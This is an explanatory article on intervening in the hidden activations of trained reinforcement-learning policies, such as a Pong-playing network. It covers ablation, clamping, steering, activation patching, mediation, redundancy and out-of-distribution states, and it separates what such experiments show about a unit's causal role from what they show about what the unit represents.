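# Intervening on the activations of trained policies: what it shows about causes and what it leaves open about meaning

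## A trained policy and two questions about its hidden activations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A policy is the rule that picks the program's action in each situation. In current systems the rule is usually a neural network that takes in an observation, such as a game screen or the readings from a robot's joints, and outputs a probability for each action. Some networks also carry a memory from one moment to the next. The many thousands of numbers that define the calculation are set by training, not written by hand, so a policy can play a game very well while the people who trained it cannot say how.

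They can, however, inspect every number inside it, and they can overwrite one while the network is running and watch how the behaviour changes. Work of this kind belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* as reverse engineering a network's computations into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. Overwriting a number shows what it does, but researchers usually also want to know what it represents, such as whether it stands for the height of the ball. It is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

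### From the screen to an action

*Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) describes a small network that plays the Atari game Pong. The network has a common layout and includes all the parts that matter here. Its input is four successive greyscale frames of the game, each 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. The input includes several frames because a single one would not show which way the ball is moving.

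These numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each unit does one small calculation. It multiplies its inputs by weights, totals the results and adds a constant, the bias. Then it applies the ReLU function (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total as it is and replaces a negative total with zero:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

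Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. For example, a unit might have two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −1. Inputs of 3 and 1 give a total of 4, so the unit outputs 4. Inputs of 1 and 3 give a total of −2, so it outputs zero. The weights and bias stay fixed after training, but the activation, which is the unit's output for a particular input, changes from screen to screen as the ball moves. If the total is negative on every screen, the unit always outputs zero, and Norton calls such a unit dead.

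The first three layers of the Pong network are convolutional. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes its inputs from one small patch of the image, and the same set of weights, called a filter, is used for every patch. Sliding a filter across the whole image produces a grid of activations called a channel. A large number in the top left of a channel means that something in the top left of the screen matched the filter, so the channel is a coarse map of where the filter matched. Norton's *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an earlier study of the same kind of agent, reports 32 filters in the first layer and 64 in each of the next two. Each grid in the third layer is only 7 by 7, so the layer's 64 channels contain 3,136 activations in total.

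Two dense layers of 64 units follow. Every unit in a dense layer receives all the outputs of the layer before it, so the layer's 64 activations form a list, or vector, rather than a map. A "hidden" layer is simply any layer between the input (the screen) and the output (the action). A feature, in the broad sense, is any internal quantity that a researcher singles out for study. It may be one neuron, a whole channel, or a direction in activation space, which is a fixed weighted mixture of several activations. Bereska and Gavves use the word more narrowly, for quantities that don't break down into simpler independent ones, but researchers rarely know at the start of a study which quantities those are.

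After the dense layers the network divides into two branches. One of them, the policy head, ends in a score for each action. These scores are the action logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns the set of them into probabilities. If the actions are up, down and stay, with logits u, d and s, then

P(up) = e^u / (e^u + e^d + e^s)

If the logit for "up" is 2 and the other two logits are 0, the upward move has a probability of 79 percent. Raising the logit for "up" to 3 increases that probability to 91 percent. So a hidden unit that adds to this logit makes the upward move more likely, but not certain.

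The other branch, the value head, outputs a single number that estimates how much reward is still to come. The reward in Pong is the score, which runs from −21 for losing every point to +21 for winning every point. An agent with both heads is called an actor-critic agent, with the policy as the actor and the value estimate as the critic. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) typically gave their agents one output for the policy and one for the value, which shared all the earlier layers.

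The value head is used for training. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls the critic "a learned measuring instrument". If the value head predicts that the agent will win the next point and it does, training changes little. If the agent wins a point that the value head predicted it would lose, training makes the actions that led to the win more likely, because the result was better than predicted. At test time, the policy head alone chooses actions. *Parallel Heuristic Search as Inference for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025) describes discarding the critic after training as standard, although the method it proposes uses the critic in a search over possible actions. The controller in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (2025) also needs only the policy when it runs on the real instrument.

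A unit in the layers that the two heads share may serve mainly the value head. Its activation can then follow the game closely, but overwriting it would change the estimate of the score without changing how the paddle moves. In one Pong network with only three active neurons, Norton separates neurons that discriminate between actions from neurons that encode value.

### The variables of Pong

Pong suits this research largely because it is so simple. Each side moves a paddle up and down and tries to get the ball past the other. Norton describes the game with roughly five continuous variables, drawn from the positions and velocities of the ball and the two paddles. A strict count is a little higher, since the ball alone needs two numbers for its position and two for its velocity. A researcher can read the positions from the game's memory and compare them with the network's activations.

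The opponent's paddle is controlled by code that makes it follow the ball's height with a small delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a correlation above 99 percent between the two heights. This causes trouble because, during ordinary play, the ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly interchangeable cues to the ball's height.

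### What a unit does and what it stands for

Suppose a researcher raises the activation of one of the 64 units in a dense layer while the policy is playing, and sees the agent's paddle move up. We can ask two questions about this unit.

The causal question asks for the unit's causal role, which is the effect that changing its activation has on later computation and behaviour. The researcher has at least the beginning of an answer, since a higher activation makes an upward move more likely. How much this shows about the unit's causal role depends on which of several methods the researcher used to change the activation.

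The semantic question is what the unit stands for. A semantic claim ties a feature to a named thing, such as the height of the ball. That label would fit the experiment, since a high ball calls for a high paddle. The height of the opponent's paddle would also fit, as would the gap between the ball and the agent's own paddle, which is how far the agent still has to move. The unit might also stand for nothing in particular on the screen and be a late step in producing the upward move, whatever the reason for it. In each case, raising the unit's activation would push the paddle up.

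We can record the unit during a few hundred rallies, without changing the network, and see what its activation rises and falls with. These observations help us form guesses, but they don't answer either question.

A correlation between a unit's activation and something in the game cannot settle the causal question, because the unit may have no effect on play. The later layers may give it weights close to zero, or it may affect only the value head. Networks do encode information that doesn't help with their task. In a synthetic task from *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), the experimenters distributed a property randomly through the data so that it was useless for the task. They could still detect it in the network's activations well above chance.

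It also cannot settle the semantic question, because a unit that the policy does use may correlate with several things. In Pong this is nearly unavoidable, since any unit that rises with the ball in ordinary play will also rise with the opponent's paddle. A separate difficulty is that some units respond to unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves call these units polysemantic, and give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. A single name for such a neuron would be wrong even if it fitted most of the cases a researcher looked at.

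### What a probe can show

The standard tool for observation is the probe, a small model that a researcher trains to predict a named property from a network's activations. If the probe predicts well on inputs it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the property. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) compare probes to thermometers in the hidden layers. The comparison is fair because a probe measures the activations without changing the network.

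For example, Zhang (2026) probed two world models in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* World models predict the next screens of a game and do not choose actions, but the procedure is the same for a policy. Zhang ran 10,000 frames of Pong through each network, saved the activations at every layer, and took the true position of the ball and the heights of the two paddles from the game's memory. The simplest probes predicted these values using weighted sums of the activations. For the ball's position, they reached an R² of 0.97 on one network and 0.98 on the other, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

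Such scores are high, and they indicate what someone could extract from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that probing alone does not show whether a model depends on that information in its decisions. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that early work largely assumed that it does.

A probe can also score well without detecting the property it was meant to detect. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes meant to detect whether a language model represents a sentence as true. The probes did well on sentences like those they were trained on but failed on negated ones, so they were probably detecting some other property that correlated with truth in the training sentences.

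In Pong, a probe could predict the ball's height well from a layer that contains only the height of the opponent's paddle. If the two heights have a correlation of 0.99 in ordinary play, a linear prediction of the ball's height from the paddle's height has an R² of 0.99 squared, or about 0.98. The paddle's height can't fully explain the results for Zhang's networks, because it gives no comparable help in predicting the ball's horizontal position. But for the ball's height, an R² of about 0.98 in ordinary play is compatible with either label, "ball height" or "opponent's paddle height".

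### Why the label matters

In the unaltered game, it hardly matters whether a researcher names the unit after the ball or the opponent's paddle. The unit's activation rises whenever the two rise, so both names lead to nearly the same predictions on nearly every screen. Under either name, the researcher knows that raising the activation sends the policy's paddle up. One could therefore argue that the label is a matter of taste.

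The predictions differ when the environment changes. Suppose someone edits the game to make the opponent's paddle invisible, but the paddle still plays and the ball looks the same. The policy should keep returning shots if it steers by units that represent the ball's height, but it should start to miss if those units represent the height of the opponent's paddle, because they have lost their input. An engineer who had labeled the units "ball height" would expect the edit to be harmless. That would have been badly wrong for the agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained on ordinary Pong, which dropped to the level of random play when the opponent disappeared.

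The engineer could not have anticipated this from the causal finding, because raising the unit could move the paddle up just as reliably in the edited game as in the original.

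## Kinds of intervention and the causal claims they support

Epidemiologists and others who study causes can usually observe only part of a system and can rarely alter it at will. Neural networks are easier to study. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, points out that researchers know a network's causal structure completely, down to individual parameters. They can also read every variable at once and run as many interventions as they like. It is harder to choose an intervention and say what its result supports. A researcher can set a unit in the Pong network to zero, hold it at a high value or copy its value from another screen, and these experiments can give very different results for the same unit.

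### The network as a causal model

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a function that determines its value from the others. A network already has this form. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a network with two hidden layers as

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

For a policy, X is the observation, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of the hidden layers, and Y is the action logits. These equations are deterministic, and randomness enters only afterwards, when the policy draws an action from its probabilities.

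An intervention changes one of the equations. The notation do(h = v) means that the constant v replaces the function that normally computes the activation h. Earlier layers keep their values, and later layers compute as usual from the new value. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), which presents a theory of when a simpler model is faithful to a network, calls this a hard intervention. In a soft intervention, another function replaces the original one, so the new value can still depend on the input.

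Setting an activation to a value is different from observing it at that value. Suppose h is usually 0 when the ball is low. On screens where h = 0, the policy will mostly move down, but the cause may be other units that also respond to a low ball. If a researcher applies do(h = 0) while the ball is high, the other units in its layer keep their high-ball values, so any change in the logits must come from the change in h.

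### Five ways to replace an activation

A hypothetical unit in the last dense layer has an activation h that rises from 0 to 8 with the ball's height and averages 3 in ordinary play. It affects only the logit for "up", which equals 0.5h − 1. The logits for "down" and "stay" are both 0. On the current screen the ball is high and h is 6.

| Intervention | New value of h | Logit for "up" | Probability of "up" |
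|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 79% |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1 | 16% |
| Mean ablation | 3 | 0.5 | 45% |
| Clamping at 8 | 8 | 3 | 91% |
| Adding −2 | 4 | 1 | 58% |
| Patching from a low-ball screen where h is 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 23% |

Zero ablation sets h to 0 on every screen, so h no longer carries any information about the current one. But h is normally 0 when the ball is at the bottom, so the later layers also receive a false signal when the ball is elsewhere. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the false signal "spoofing".

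Mean ablation also deletes what h carries about the current screen. In this example, the inserted value is typical of a ball a little below the middle, which is a less extreme error. The average depends on which inputs the researcher includes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation removes information that varies across those inputs and preserves whatever is constant across them. If the researcher averaged h over high-ball screens only, the replacement would still indicate a high ball. For a convolutional channel, the researcher can average each grid position separately, which preserves the channel's usual spatial pattern, or use a single average for the whole grid, which removes that pattern too.

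It isn't obvious in advance whether zero or mean ablation does less damage. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zeroing significantly less damaging in convolutional image classifiers. Li and Janson's results for the language model GPT-2-small point the other way. For each component, they searched for the constant that disturbed the model's predictions least when it replaced the component's value. Any constant deletes everything the component carries about the input, so damage beyond this minimum must come from spoofing, the false signal that the replacement value introduces. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero and 33.0 percent as much as the mean. Ranking those components by zero ablation would therefore mostly measure the effect of spoofing.

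With clamping, the experimenter chooses the value. Trying several values shows how the output responds. In the example, clamping h at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 gives logits of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats every ablation as a clamp whose strength depends on the data. Zeroing the invented unit always sets h to 0, but this changes h by 6 when the ball is high and by only 1 on the low-ball screen. In a convolutional channel, the experimenter can also clamp a single grid position, which inserts a signal at one place on the screen and leaves the rest of the map unchanged.

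Adding a vector is a soft intervention that shifts several activations at once, from h to h + αv, where v is the direction of the shift and α is its strength. The same shift on every screen preserves the differences between screens, so it deletes nothing by itself. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) tests such methods on a policy that can reach its goal in a gridworld by either of two routes. The intervention is applied between two layers and does not change the weights or biases. Some of the methods build the vector by contrasting activations from successful trips along the desired route with those from successful trips along the other. Such a vector may contain a preference for the route, but it can also contain any other difference between the trips, including which squares the agent was standing on.

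Patching replaces an activation's value with its value on a donor input. This removes information about the current input and inserts information about the donor, so the choice of donor determines what the experiment can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A donor sentence about the Louvre helps find the activations that carry information about the landmark, while an Italian version of the original sentence helps find those that carry information about the language. In Pong, a donor screen could have the ball at a different height but moving the same way, or at the same height but moving the opposite way. If the donor differs in both respects, a change in the action could be due to either. Researchers also patch from many randomly chosen donors and average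 the results. This removes the link to the current screen on average, but each run still inserts a specific value from another screen.

### Scoring a patch

Most patching experiments use a pair of inputs. On the clean input the policy shows the behaviour of interest. On the corrupted input, which should otherwise be as similar as possible, it doesn't. The corrupted input need not be damaged in any way: the clean screen might simply show a high ball and the corrupted one a low ball. The researcher runs the policy on the corrupted screen, replaces some activations with their clean values, and measures how much of the behaviour returns:

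normalised patching effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

All the terms are values of the same measure. An effect of 0 means that the patch restored nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it restored the clean value in full. Suppose that patching one channel gives these results:

| Run | "Up" logit | "Down" logit | "Stay" logit | "Up" minus "down" | Probability of "up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
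| Clean | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 90.9% |
| Corrupted | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 21.2% |
| Patched | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 66.5% |

If the measure is the "up" logit minus the "down" logit, the effect is (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 2/4 = 0.5. If it is the probability of moving up, the same patch has an effect of 0.65. If the researcher records only whether "up" is the most likely action, the effect is 1, because the patched policy gives "up" the highest probability, as the clean one does.

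Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the difference in logits most. In the networks they discuss, components mostly add to the logits, and the same addition can change a probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. But a patch that merely disrupts the network can also increase the logit difference by lowering the "down" logit, so it helps to look at each logit separately.

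Many robot policies output continuous movements and have no logits to compare. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) instead computes the robot's path from the predicted commands and scores a patch by how far it shifts that path, on a normalised scale. The policies generate movements from random noise, so the experimenters used the same noise with and without the patch, because different noise could also have shifted the path.

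Effects below 0 or above 1 can occur even when units' contributions simply add up. Suppose that two units, A and B, each add a number to the "up" minus "down" difference. On the clean screen, A contributes 5 and B contributes −2, for a total of 3. On the corrupted screen, A contributes −1 and B contributes 0, for a total of −1. If we patch A's clean value into the corrupted run, the total is 5 and the effect is (5 + 1)/4 = 1.5, because the patch restores A's clean contribution without B's negative one. If we patch B instead, the total is −3 and the effect is −0.5, because B works against the behaviour. Values outside the range can also arise when the patched activations interact nonlinearly with the rest of the network. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, takes such values as a sign of this interaction, but the example produces them without it.

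A very small denominator can also produce extreme values. If the clean and corrupted runs differ by only 0.1, a patch that changes the measure by 0.3 has an effect of 3 or −3. Asiaee's version of the formula clips values to the range 0 to 1, which makes averages more stable but would record B's effect as 0, as if B did nothing.

### Necessary for what, sufficient for what

The patch can also go the other way. The researcher runs the policy on the clean input, replaces some activations with their corrupted values, and measures how much of the behaviour disappears:

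normalised loss = (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted)

Heimersheim and Nanda connect patching in the two directions with sufficiency and necessity. Both terms can be defined exactly for a given set of clean and corrupted input pairs, a measure and a threshold, such as 0.9. A group of activations is sufficient to restore the behaviour if copying its clean values into the corrupted runs gives an average patching effect of at least 0.9. The group is necessary to maintain the behaviour if copying its corrupted values into the clean runs gives an average loss of at least 0.9.

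The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose unit A equals 1 when the ball is high, unit B equals 1 when the ball is approaching, and each is otherwise 0. Both equal 1 on the clean screen and 0 on the corrupted screen. A later unit C, which drives the upward move, combines them. If C is an AND gate, it equals 1 only when both A and B do, as in C = max(0, A + B − 1). If C is an OR gate, it equals 1 when at least one does.

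| Patch to A alone | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean value into the corrupted run | C stays at 0: effect 0 | C rises to 1: effect 1 |
| Corrupted value into the clean run | C falls to 0: loss 1 | C stays at 1: loss 0 |

A is necessary but not sufficient in the AND gate, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR gate. A researcher who only copied clean values into corrupted runs would therefore miss both inputs of an AND gate, and one who only copied corrupted values into clean runs would miss both inputs of an OR gate. OR gates matter in practice because networks often contain redundant components.

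"Sufficient" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The patched activations produce the behaviour only together with the rest of the network, which is still running, and they carry the results of everything computed before them. If a researcher copies all 64 activations of the Pong network's last dense layer from the clean run, the action logits will match the clean ones exactly, because the policy head has no other input. The effect is 1 by construction, so the researcher can't use it to identify which earlier channels located the ball.

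A claim of necessity or sufficiency can fail when the inputs, the replacement values or the measure change. A unit may be necessary for moving up when the ball approaches but make no difference when it recedes. Asiaee used a network that recognises handwritten digits to show how much the choice of interventions matters. He compared the network with a compressed version that kept half the units in one layer, swapping matching activations in both and checking whether they still predicted the same digit. The two agreed in 98.4 percent of tests when each activation had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but in only 55.9 percent when the chance was 50 percent. These figures measure fidelity under different families of interventions, so neither is the "true" fidelity.

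### Mediation and paths

A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect. Here the cause is a change of input, say from a high ball to a low one, and the outcome is the policy's output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) uses this idea as a common framework for interpretability studies. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applies the standard definitions to neurons, and they carry over directly to a policy's activations:

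- The total effect is the change in the measure when the whole input changes from clean to corrupted.
- The indirect effect through h is the change when h takes its corrupted value and everything else that doesn't depend on h stays clean.
- The direct effect is the change when the input becomes corrupted but h keeps its clean value.

These effects give the two measures used in the patching experiments. The normalised loss is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, and the normalised patching effect is 1 minus the ratio of the direct effect to the total effect. For a given set of input pairs and a given measure, h mediates the whole effect if the indirect effect equals the total effect and the direct effect is zero. It mediates part of the effect if the indirect effect is some fraction of the total.

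The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect when the contributions are additive, but not in general. In the AND example, giving A its corrupted value lowers C from 1 to 0. Corrupting the input while A keeps its clean value also lowers C to 0, because B is then 0. The direct and indirect effects are each −1, so they sum to −2, but the total effect is −1. We therefore can't divide the behaviour into a share that belongs to A and a remainder that belongs to the rest.

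Patching can show that a unit matters, but not the route by which it affects the output. Suppose unit A feeds a later unit B, where B = 2A, and the "up" logit is A + B. A is 3 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, so the clean logit is 9. Ordinary patching of A's corrupted value into the clean run changes both the direct route and the route through B, lowering the logit to 3.

Path patching tests the connection from A to B alone. The researcher saves A's corrupted value of 1 and recomputes B in the clean run as though A were 1, which gives B = 2. The researcher then runs the clean input with B fixed at 2 while every other part of the network receives A's clean value of 3. The logit is now 3 + 2 = 5, so 4 of the 6 points of the fall pass through B, and the other 2 go straight from A to the output. *The Hydra Effect* also calls these routes indirect and direct, but it uses the words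 for how a unit's own influence travels, not for how the input's influence passes through or around the unit.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method to hypotheses about many paths at once. A hypothesis lists the paths that matter for a behaviour, and the researcher tests it by feeding a different input into all the other paths. If the hypothesis is right, the output shouldn't change. They tried this on a two-layer language model that continues repeated text by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what came next. They scored each hypothesis by how much of the behaviour it explained, with 0 percent being as inaccurate as assuming that the copying components don't matter. A simple and plausible account of the paths scored only 28.2 percent, and a revised version with additional paths scored 48.6 percent.

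### One action or a whole game

Unlike an image classifier's outputs, a policy's actions affect the inputs it receives next, so a researcher can measure an intervention on a policy in two ways. In a single-step test, the researcher gives the altered and unaltered policies the same observations and compares their logits or actions. In a closed-loop rollout, the altered policy keeps acting, and the researcher compares its final score with the unaltered policy's.

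An intervention's effect on a single step can be much smaller or larger than its effect on a whole episode. Suppose an intervention gives a robot a 1 percent chance of dropping a cup at each step. A single-step test would show almost no effect, but the robot has only a 13 percent chance of still holding the cup after 200 steps. In Pong, an intervention might reverse the paddle's movement whenever the ball is travelling away. This would greatly change the paddle's actions, but the score could stay the same if the paddle has time to get back.

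*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. The researchers shifted activations by a fixed amount to make the robot hold its arm higher. The arm rose, but with strong shifts the success rate dropped to as low as 1.8 percent, compared with 71.37 percent for the unaltered policy. When a controller adjusted the strength of the shift during the task, success stayed close to the unaltered rate. The activations had the expected causal effect on arm height with both methods, but the effect on task success depended on how the researchers applied the shift.

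*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) found a similar reversal, although its experiments disturbed the robot's sensor readings rather than the policy's activations. Among 16 policies of one type, those that looked more robust in single-step tests, where they did not act, tended to succeed less often when they did act, even with perfect sensor readings. The rank correlation was 0.93, so the single-step score was informative, but choosing the policy that scored as most robust would have meant choosing the worst one.

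A single-step test needs matched conditions. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) isolates the effect of changing a robot's instruction by first recording the policy's inputs at each planning point of one successful rollout. It then reruns the policy at each point with the original and altered instructions, keeping the images, robot state, memory and random noise the same. The same procedure works for an altered activation. However, it only covers states that the unaltered policy reached, so it can miss failures in states that only the altered policy would reach. An intermediate option is to intervene for one step and let the unaltered policy finish the episode, which shows how much that one changed action worsens the outcome.

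In *How Do You Act?*, an early ablation study of control agents, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) trained an actor-critic agent on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a moving cart, and balancing a pole that starts upright on a cart. The policy network had hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. The researchers set blocks of neighbouring units, covering 5 to 90 percent of a layer, to zero for a whole episode and recorded the total reward as a closed-loop score. They knew of no earlier work that had used ablation to interpret what such agents learn.

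Larger ablations did more damage on average, but the results varied widely. Zeroing 30 percent of the first layer had no effect on balancing, and some ablations improved the swing-up scores. On the cart swing-up task, removing a block of 20 first-layer units usually did little harm, but removing either of two particular blocks caused the agent to fail. The first layer mattered more for the two swing-up tasks and the second for the two cart tasks, so Meyes and colleagues suggested that the first layer represents how to swing up the pole and the second how to control the cart. The scores support claims about which units the agent needs for each task, at least for the single agent they trained on each, but they don't establish what those units represent, because removing any step that a task depends on will lower the reward.

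Meyes and colleagues also tracked the activations over time. In one failed episode on the cart task, the damaged agent's activations differed slightly from the normal pattern at the start and completely once it began to lose the pole. The early difference is probably the more direct effect of the ablation. By the time the pole was falling, the agent was in states the intact agent never reached, where an intact network would also have produced unusual activations. Running the intact network on the observations from the failed episode would separate the effect of the missing units from the effect of the new states.

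## How an intervention can misstate the causal structure

The pole-balancing agent that Meyes and colleagues trained did just as well with 30 percent of its first layer set to zero. The agent may have made no use of those units, or it may have used them alongside others that did the same job. The score would be the same in both cases, so an accurate measurement can still lead to a false conclusion about which parts of a network produce a behaviour.

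### Two units that do the same job

Suppose that units A and B in a Pong policy each output 4 when the ball is high and 0 when it is low. A later unit computes C = max(0, 4 − A − B), and the logit for "up" is 3 − C. The other two logits are 0. On a high-ball screen, ablation gives these results:

| Units set to zero | A + B | C | Logit for "up" | Probability of "up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 3 | 91% |
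| A | 4 | 0 | 3 | 91% |
| B | 4 | 0 | 3 | 91% |
| A and B | 0 | 4 | −1 | 16% |

A researcher who tested one unit at a time would find that neither has any effect, although removing both lowers the logit by 4. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measures this kind of dependence by subtracting the two separate effects from the joint effect. Here the result is 4 − 0 − 0 = 4, but it would be 0 if the effects added up.

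A backup can also stay inactive until the main component is removed. Suppose instead that B outputs 4 only when the ball is high and A is at 0, and that the logit for "up" is A + B − 1. In ordinary play B is always 0, so it appears to do nothing. When the researcher zeroes A, B rises to 4 and the logit stays at 3. *The Hydra Effect* reports similar compensation in language models, where later layers made up for one that the researchers had removed. To see what A contributes by itself, the researcher can zero A while holding B at its usual value of 0, which lowers the logit to −1.

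Trained policies also have redundant parts. For example, one that learned to find cheese in a maze has several channels that respond to the cheese. Researchers can address this by removing units in combination, but the combinations soon become too many to test. The 64 units in the Pong network's last dense layer form 2,016 pairs and about 18 quintillion groups of all sizes. A researcher can test every subset of twelve units, since there are only 4,096.

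### Several groups that produce the same change

Yavuz did this in language models, after a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. The group clearly matters, but the demonstration doesn't show that all 18 neurons matter, or that no other group would have the same effect.

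Yavuz used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba first and then Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer counted as flipped if the logit for "Simba" overtook the logit for "Scar".

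Copying all 12 neurons flipped the answer in 28 of 32 cases, and copying 12 random neurons never did. But the smallest subset that could flip the answer had between one and eight neurons, so the full group was never necessary. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. Yavuz identified these subsets from the logits and did not check what text the model would write when they were copied.

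Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the correct answer's logit led by less than 4, and in 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the finding is exploratory, but we would expect it from simple arithmetic. Suppose that six units each add 1 to the lead of "up" over "down". If the lead is 1.5, removing any two units reverses it, and the six units contain three separate pairs. If the lead is 3.5, reversing it requires removing four units, and any two groups of four must share at least two members. So whether a group looks indispensable depends partly on how close the decision was.

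The comparison with random neurons rules out the possibility that copying any 12 neurons from those layers would flip the answer, although Yavuz drew only one random group per question. It can't show that the selected neurons carry "Simba" specifically. When Yavuz copied the selected neurons' activations from an unrelated two-step question, the correct answer's lead still fell by a median of 85 to 92 percent, depending on the model. Much of the original effect could therefore have come from disrupting the right answer.

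In another experiment the random control was even less informative. A small model chose between two capitals, such as Paris and Stockholm. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the correct answer's lead by 27 percent, and the effect carried over to reworded and new questions. Zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. Yet replacing the 12 selected activations with their values from other capital questions changed the lead by about 1 percent at most, because they were nearly constant across questions. Similarly, a Pong unit that outputs 2.5 on every screen would act as an extra bias. Zeroing it might well stop the paddle from moving up, even though its output carries no information about where the ball is.

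Yavuz recommends comparing a group of neurons with random neurons and with the group's own values on other inputs. Yavuz also recommends reporting how small a subset is enough and how large the original lead was. Even with these checks, the smallest subset is only the smallest among the 12 candidates. The selection favoured neurons with strong individual effects, so it could have missed neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz also cites earlier work on small networks in which several circuits, or sets of connected components, reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit fitted several interpretations.

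### Activations that never occur naturally

Suppose unit A tracks the height of the ball and unit B tracks the height of the opponent's paddle. In ordinary play, their activations rise and fall together. If a researcher takes A's activation from a screen where the ball is low and patches it into one where the ball is high, A is low while B is high. Each value occurs in ordinary play, but the two almost never occur together.

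Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that patching single units must eventually produce states that don't occur naturally, unless every combination of the units' natural values also occurs naturally. In their simplest case, the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Patching the first unit's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc.

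Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move the activations of language models. One method adds the average difference in activations between two conditions. Another replaces activations with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses them as a few active features. The third, distributed alignment search, learns directions that, when patched, change the output as a proposed causal model predicts. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the altered activations would have to move to match the natural ones. For all three methods, it was larger than the distance between sets of natural activations. They stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

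Some divergence is harmless. If the next layer uses only the sum A + B, raising A by 1 and lowering B by 1 changes nothing downstream. Changes that a layer's weights cancel out in this way make up its null-space. Divergence can do harm when it switches on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct an example with four activations, h₁ to h₄, that feed three ReLU units:

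- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs class A if the three units' total is above zero. Each class has two natural inputs. The researcher tries to turn class B into class A by adding the average difference between the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input | h₁ to h₄ | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
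| Class A, second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, shifted | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, shifted | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The shift works on both class B inputs. On the first, it works only through u₃, which is 0 on every natural input, so that success is not evidence of how the network recognises class A. A researcher could detect this by listing the units that become active only under the intervention.

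Hidden pathways can also change behaviour later. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a class C and a number that represents context. The first shifted input still gives class A, as intended, when that number is low, but it gives class C when the number is between 0.75 and 1, which no natural input would do in that context. A policy in a closed-loop rollout keeps encountering new contexts, so an intervention that looks safe on recorded screens may not stay safe.

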